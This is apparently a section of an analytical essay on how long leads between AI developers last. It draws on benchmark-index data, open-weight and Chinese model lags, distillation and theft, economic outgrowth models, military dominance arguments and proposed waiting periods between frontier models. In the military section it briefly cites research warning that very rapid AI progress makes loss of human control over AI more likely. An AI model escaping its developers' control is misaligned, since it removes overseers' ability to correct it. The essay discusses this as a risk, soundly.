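A five-point lead is also not much larger than the errors in the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, three points below its October score. Epoch AI updates scores as new results arrive, and its 90% intervals for the best models typically extend about three points either way.

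### Gaps behind a tie

Two models with the same benchmark score can differ a lot in use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, so Fable 5.2 left about half as much of the work undone.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65% in the October round, which Hong and colleagues ran. OpenAI's newer model had therefore gained several points on the index without improving its average on this kind of work. But that round had only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once. In a test that small, going from zero to full marks on two tasks would raise the average by 18 points, so the November gap could be partly luck.

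Which model leads also depends on the field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a score of 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

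Models also differ in cost. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models for intelligence, but each task in its test took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54, the most of any model compared.

### How often the record changes hands

The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to show which company had the highest-scoring model.

| Company | Model that took the record | Date | Time in the lead |
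|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 29 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 31 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 weeks |
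| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 26 weeks |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took the record in June 2026. According to the website Globaia, which uses the same index, the lead had changed 12 times by the time the record reached 174.

Two rivals have repeatedly overtaken OpenAI, but OpenAI held the record score for 86% of the time between March 2023 and June 2026, and neither rival kept it for longer than 12 weeks. Some of these changes in the lead may not be real. For example, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

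The biggest jump came in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had found a better way to train models and improved on o1-mini within three months, but Google still overtook OpenAI by the end of March 2025.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the internal values needed to run them. These open-weight models are a useful measure of how long a leader's abilities stay exclusive, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

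In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index, behind the leading models. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points. In later tests of particular skills, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was longer, at about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity. On a cybersecurity version of the index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, while the leaders scored 171.

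At the trend rate, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close, not four. A lag in months usually measures how long ago closed models first reached the open model's level. Open models can take much longer than that to reach the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

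An Interconnects review predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. It makes an exception for coding, where model developers can learn from public code and check answers automatically.

Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones. For each Chinese model in the table, the lag is the time between the release of the first American model that scored at least as high and the Chinese model's own release.

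| Chinese model | Released | Lag in months | Points behind the American record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 5 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Between the first and last rows, the lag fell by more than two thirds, but the gap in points grew. In 2023 and early 2024 the American record barely rose, so a 3-point gap took more than a year to close. By 2026 it was rising so quickly that a larger gap corresponded to a lag of only a few months.

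These lags are the shortest possible, because each model is most competitive on the day it comes out. A two-point error in a score can also change a lag by months. With that much noise, the figures since early 2025 don't show a steady rise or fall.

Some American companies are behind the Chinese company Moonshot. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157, while the latest models from Meta and xAI scored 154.

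### How advances spread

Followers have kept up partly by using what leaders discovered, most simply by reading about it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on that design the next year. Secrecy slows this but doesn't stop it. OpenAI didn't publish how it had trained its first reasoning models in September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than OpenAI's o1-preview, and published its training method.

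A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this with one of Meta's Llama models, using answers from its own R1 model. In one set of Epoch AI scores, the original Llama has 127 points, R1 has 138, and the retrained Llama has 136, so distillation closed about 85% of the gap.

DeepSeek shared its own model's answers, but a company could also try to train on a rival model's answers without permission. Osmani, a software engineer, notes that Anthropic has a safeguard against competitors doing this with Claude and keeps the details secret because they would help people get around it.

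People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Three years later, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model. Experienced staff don't guarantee such a quick rise, though. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025, and its best model in July 2026 was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier.

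Finally, a rival can benefit from theft. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in 2026.

Ideas, answers, people and files can move between companies without chips moving with them. A follower can therefore match a leader's methods but lack the chips to run them on the same scale.

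### Why the true gaps may be larger

Epoch AI can usually score only the models it can use, and companies may keep better ones to themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it didn't release a model of that class to everyone until it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. In late April, Anthropic appeared to be six points behind OpenAI, because its best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156 and OpenAI's best scored 162. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, which also scored 162, the two companies were actually level.

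A restricted version isn't always a better model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Followers can have unreleased models too, as OpenAI's eight-day recovery in November suggests. Public scores can therefore make a lead look larger or smaller than it is.

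Scores also don't measure how much computing power each company has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, which came out four months later and scored 3.5 points lower. More computing power doesn't always produce a better model. xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much as V3.2, by a speculative estimate, and scored less than one point higher. But a company with 16 times as many chips as its rival could run 16 times as many copies of an equally good model.

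The third problem is that easy tests hide differences between strong models. By the index's formula, models with 169 and 174 points should score 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. Mantell and Stewart describe a clearer case, in which models play the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. At the basic difficulty, the best models win over 90% of their games. At the hardest, two OpenAI models win 17% and 20%, while the others tested win almost none.

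Linking many benchmarks reduces this problem, but only while some of them remain hard. Companies can also train their models for well-known tests. If followers do so more than leaders, public scores will make the gap look smaller than it is.

### A record made mostly by human researchers

No developer has taken a permanent lead since 2023. After GPT-4's first year, the longest that any developer stayed ahead was about seven months, and since early 2025, newly released Chinese models have usually reached American scores within eight months. This is evidence against the claim that any lead in AI research automatically becomes permanent. But we can't tell from the scores whether leaders gained little from using their own AI, or gained a lot but their rivals soon got the same benefits.

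Nearly all of this record comes from a period when people did most of the research, because Claude's share of the work at Anthropic became substantial only during 2026. Leads from 2023 to 2025 are therefore very weak evidence of how a lead would behave if AI did most of the work.

The gap in capability could also widen while the lag in time stays the same, as it did in the example of two isolated projects. At 14 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by about 5 points, which is equivalent to the leader having twice as much computing power. If AI research sped up progress to 60 points a year, the same four months would be 20 points, equivalent to about 22 times as much computing power.

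Progress may already be accelerating somewhat. The record rose about 11 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, roughly twice the trend rate, although revisions to the index could account for part of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using this kind of data to detect a sudden speedup from automated AI research.

Such a speedup wouldn't necessarily favour the leader. Reasoning models more than doubled the rate of improvement, and DeepSeek matched the first of them within five months. But DeepSeek could at least see from OpenAI's public models that the approach worked. If a company used its best model only for its own research, rivals couldn't test it or train on its answers, and the company's lead wouldn't appear in the index until it released something.

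## When does a lead become dominance?

A company with much better AI than its rivals doesn't necessarily have any power over them. To dominate them, it has to turn its lead into something they can't win back.

A leading company could take the customers and investors that its rivals need to stay in business, but only if being ahead brings large rewards and rivals have little hope of overtaking it. A country could outgrow the rest of the world economically, which requires growth that speeds up by itself and that other countries can't copy quickly enough. A government could become strong enough to disarm everyone else. It would need an advantage large enough to overcome nuclear weapons, and time to use it before its rivals reacted.

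### Races that rivals abandon

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that in a race with a prize for coming first, even a tiny head start can make a rival give up at once, although the rival has almost the same chance of winning.

Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth $100 million, and each needs to spend $60 million to finish the research. Either company would make $40 million if it had the race to itself. If both continue to the end, a slight head start gives one of them a 51% chance of winning, so the leader can expect to lose $9 million and the follower $11 million. Each therefore wants the other to quit.

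The leader can outlast the follower because money already spent doesn't affect the decision whether to continue. Once each company has $50 million left to spend, the leader will carry on whatever the follower does, because its chance of winning is worth $51 million. The follower will quit, because its chance is worth only $49 million. Both companies can predict this, so the follower does better to quit at the start than to waste $10 million first.

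This result holds only if the research is profitable for one company but not for two, and the leader can be sure of staying ahead. A follower that might leapfrog the leader has a reason to continue. In one version of the model, the companies must make a preliminary invention before they can develop the final design. A follower that gets lucky with the preliminary invention becomes more likely to win, and the old leader may have to quit. Delayed information can also give a follower a chance, because it can speed up and overtake before the leader notices. In these versions, close rivals compete hard, but a company that falls far enough behind drops out.

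AI companies fit the leapfrogging pattern better. The record for the best model has changed hands about a dozen times since 2023, and companies can't test one another's models before release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (September 2026) judged that Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game" and noted that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row. OpenAI kept competing, and by mid-November it had roughly matched Anthropic's newest model.

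The expected size of the market helps explain why rivals keep spending. According to Karpf, Anthropic was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch, but investors who believe it would expect even a 5% share to be worth $1.5 trillion. Research could then be profitable for several companies, and a small lead wouldn't drive rivals out of the market.

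Competition could weaken if AI took over AI research. A leader whose feedback loop kept it permanently ahead would leave its rivals no hope of overtaking it, and their investors might withdraw before the gap in capability became very large.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines how the leading country in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Economies have recently grown at fairly steady rates, so a country eight times as large as another tends to stay eight times as large. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could spend its output on building more workers, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

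Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. If k is 1/1,200, the leader initially grows by 5% a year and the others by 3.3%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
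| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to pull ahead. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, the other three quarters could outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks AI might raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.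 The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

However, no country can make everything it needs, including advanced chips, which depend on specialised companies in several countries. Davidson replies that if the end of trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and that it would soon recover once its economy was doubling every year or even every week. But the losses might not be equal, since a country that lost access to chipmaking machines could suffer far more than the country that makes them.

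Davidson thinks the spread of technology is the biggest obstacle to turning a lead into dominance. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. If American companies competed to sell AI to German manufacturers, German factories would build the new robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that were making its own companies rich. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their controls on chip exports.

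Members of a coalition would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the coalition. Davidson suggests a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and a national government could stop parts of its own economy from breaking away.

In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo returned to his 2019 argument that copying wouldn't speed up along with research, so rivals would be copying obsolete designs. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo was imagining rivals without comparable AI, whereas Davidson expected them to have slightly older models or to buy access to the leader's.

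Davidson accepted that a country six months behind in a rapid intelligence explosion might copy the leader too slowly to keep up. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, leaving the follower's AI almost as good as the leader's. If factories and robots took years to multiply, the follower would then have time to catch up.

They agreed that a leader could outgrow everyone else if it controlled more than half the world's useful factories and machines within about six months of that levelling off. Kokotajlo thought a company or a small country might manage this if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson doubted that the leader's stock of machines would double in less than three months so early on. He also thought that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could demand a large share of the profits by threatening to wait for the follower.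 Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, hack it, or pay its suppliers to switch sides.

A single company would have even less time. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, according to Davidson. To exceed that, a company that acquired $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion, before its rivals matched its AI. If its capital doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after human-level AI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI would be much more capable by the end of an intelligence explosion. He still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow the rest of the world.

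Davidson's other argument is that a country could claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have enormous room to grow. If countries claimed solar energy in proportion to their output, their shares of world output wouldn't change. But a country that had 90% at that point could keep it even after everyone else matched its technology. To go from 60% to 90% by claiming solar energy, a country would need a first-mover advantage in space, and Davidson leaves open whether one exists.

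### When feedback outruns copying

A lead can also grow through ordinary business investment. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two rival blocs of countries and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if these feedback loops widen the gaps faster than copying closes them and the follower can't restore the balance.

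If neither bloc is short of hardware, and both gaps would shrink on their own, the lead grows when

effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > rate at which the quality gap closes × rate at which the use gap closes

Suppose the leader starts 10% ahead in both quality and use, and each gap would close at 20% a year on its own. Suppose also that every 1% advantage in use adds about 0.3% a year to the quality gap, and every 1% advantage in quality adds the same to the use gap. The product of the two effects is then 0.09, which exceeds the product of the two closing rates, 0.04, so the lead grows. After 20 years the leader is at about twice the follower's level on both measures. If each effect is 0.1 instead of 0.3, their product is only 0.01, and the lead shrinks to about 1% over the same period. The lead can therefore grow even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

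Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen settings. In about half of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share depends heavily on the range of settings, so it isn't an estimate of how likely the outcome is. Sytsma drew the setting for how a technology gap affects its own growth evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value means that a technology lead makes itself grow, and about 62% of runs should have had one. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the hundredfold income gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

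Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause of 80 of the 82 hundredfold gaps that arose without this research feedback. Learning from wider use could start the process, but the leader usually ran short of chips. After that, its lead grew because it could afford more chips than its rival.

A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly affected whether it grew. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. The share of runs in which the two blocs converged stayed near 20%.

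Whether a follower can stop the leader also depends partly on what causes the lead. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the income gap was fivefold and then restricted the leader's research, chips and expansion. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without research feedback, but in only 12% of those with it. Weaker restrictions imposed earlier worked better than stronger ones imposed later. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with research feedback and 14.5 years without it.

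The model leaves out alliances and most trade, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. It also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the lead could level off at a large size instead of growing without limit.

### Military superiority

Even a country with 100 times its rival's income might not be able to dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine expect even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI does all the AI research. In their scenario, the leader uses its AI to design new weapons and automated factories to mass-produce them. These could include drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and missile defences that can stop a nuclear strike. The leader then uses force, or the threat of it, to shut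 down every other AI programme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that this advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have barely begun, so it is too early to judge the prediction. But recent Chinese models have stayed within about eight months of American ones.

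The dominance argument depends on the leader getting far enough ahead, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt will happen. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. An actor at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, even if no single step gives a decisive advantage over an opponent one level behind. If a new level arrives every four months, a follower four months behind is one level behind. With the same four-month lag, it would fall 15 levels behind only if the leader began reaching a new level about every eight days.

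Better AI also takes time to change the balance of military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced slowly, so a country with brilliant designs might not be able to build enough weapons before its rivals developed similar ones.

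Rivals could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at about 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means protection against the most capable governments, and they doubt that the companies could reach 4 or 5 within a few months. If theft fails, a rival that fears domination might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The more firmly governments believe that a small lead will be decisive, the more reason they have to attack before the leader can use it.

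An intelligence explosion could produce a 15-level gap quickly, but nobody gains a strategic advantage from AI they can't control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid progress would make loss of control more likely. They accept that none of their objections is conclusive, partly because AI might improve a company's defences against theft and sabotage.

One paper concludes that racing isn't in a country's interest, because it increases the danger to everyone and its expected benefits are smaller than supporters claim. The paper illustrates this with a payoff table in which each country gets 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. The conclusion therefore depends on the country being able to influence its rival's choice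 through agreements, deterrence or its own restraint.

### A speed limit on the loop

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out principles for AI laws, including one that would slow the research feedback directly. Anyone who trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

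Slower development cycles would make a given lead in time less valuable. Suppose each generation of AI takes 90 days to develop and doubles capability. A leader 180 days ahead is two generations ahead, so its AI is four times as capable as the follower's. If a 90-day wait stretched each generation to 180 days, the same lead would be one generation, and the leader's AI would be only twice as capable.

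In practice the wait would have less effect, because companies could keep doing research with their previous models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule with a recent takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

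Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach dangerous capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

The effect on the leader also depends on who has to wait. Anthropic's commitment applies only to models that advance "the frontier of capabilities". If a law used the same wording, a follower whose new model only matched the best existing one could use its own model immediately. The follower could then gain as much as 60 to 90 days on the leader in each generation, a large part of the few months that often separate them.

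A law that applied only in the United States could help foreign rivals in the same way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter, so Lifland believes an international agreement is probably necessary.

Other critics object to AI companies designing their own rules. Before Amodei published the detailed plan, Karpf pointed out that the company calling for a slowdown was also winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, that people had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

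The waiting period would hurt the leader most if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, but other parts of the plan could do more to protect established companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the wait fourth among five principles, after risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Lawmakers could exempt companies whose models were well behind the best, but a newcomer would then face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders.
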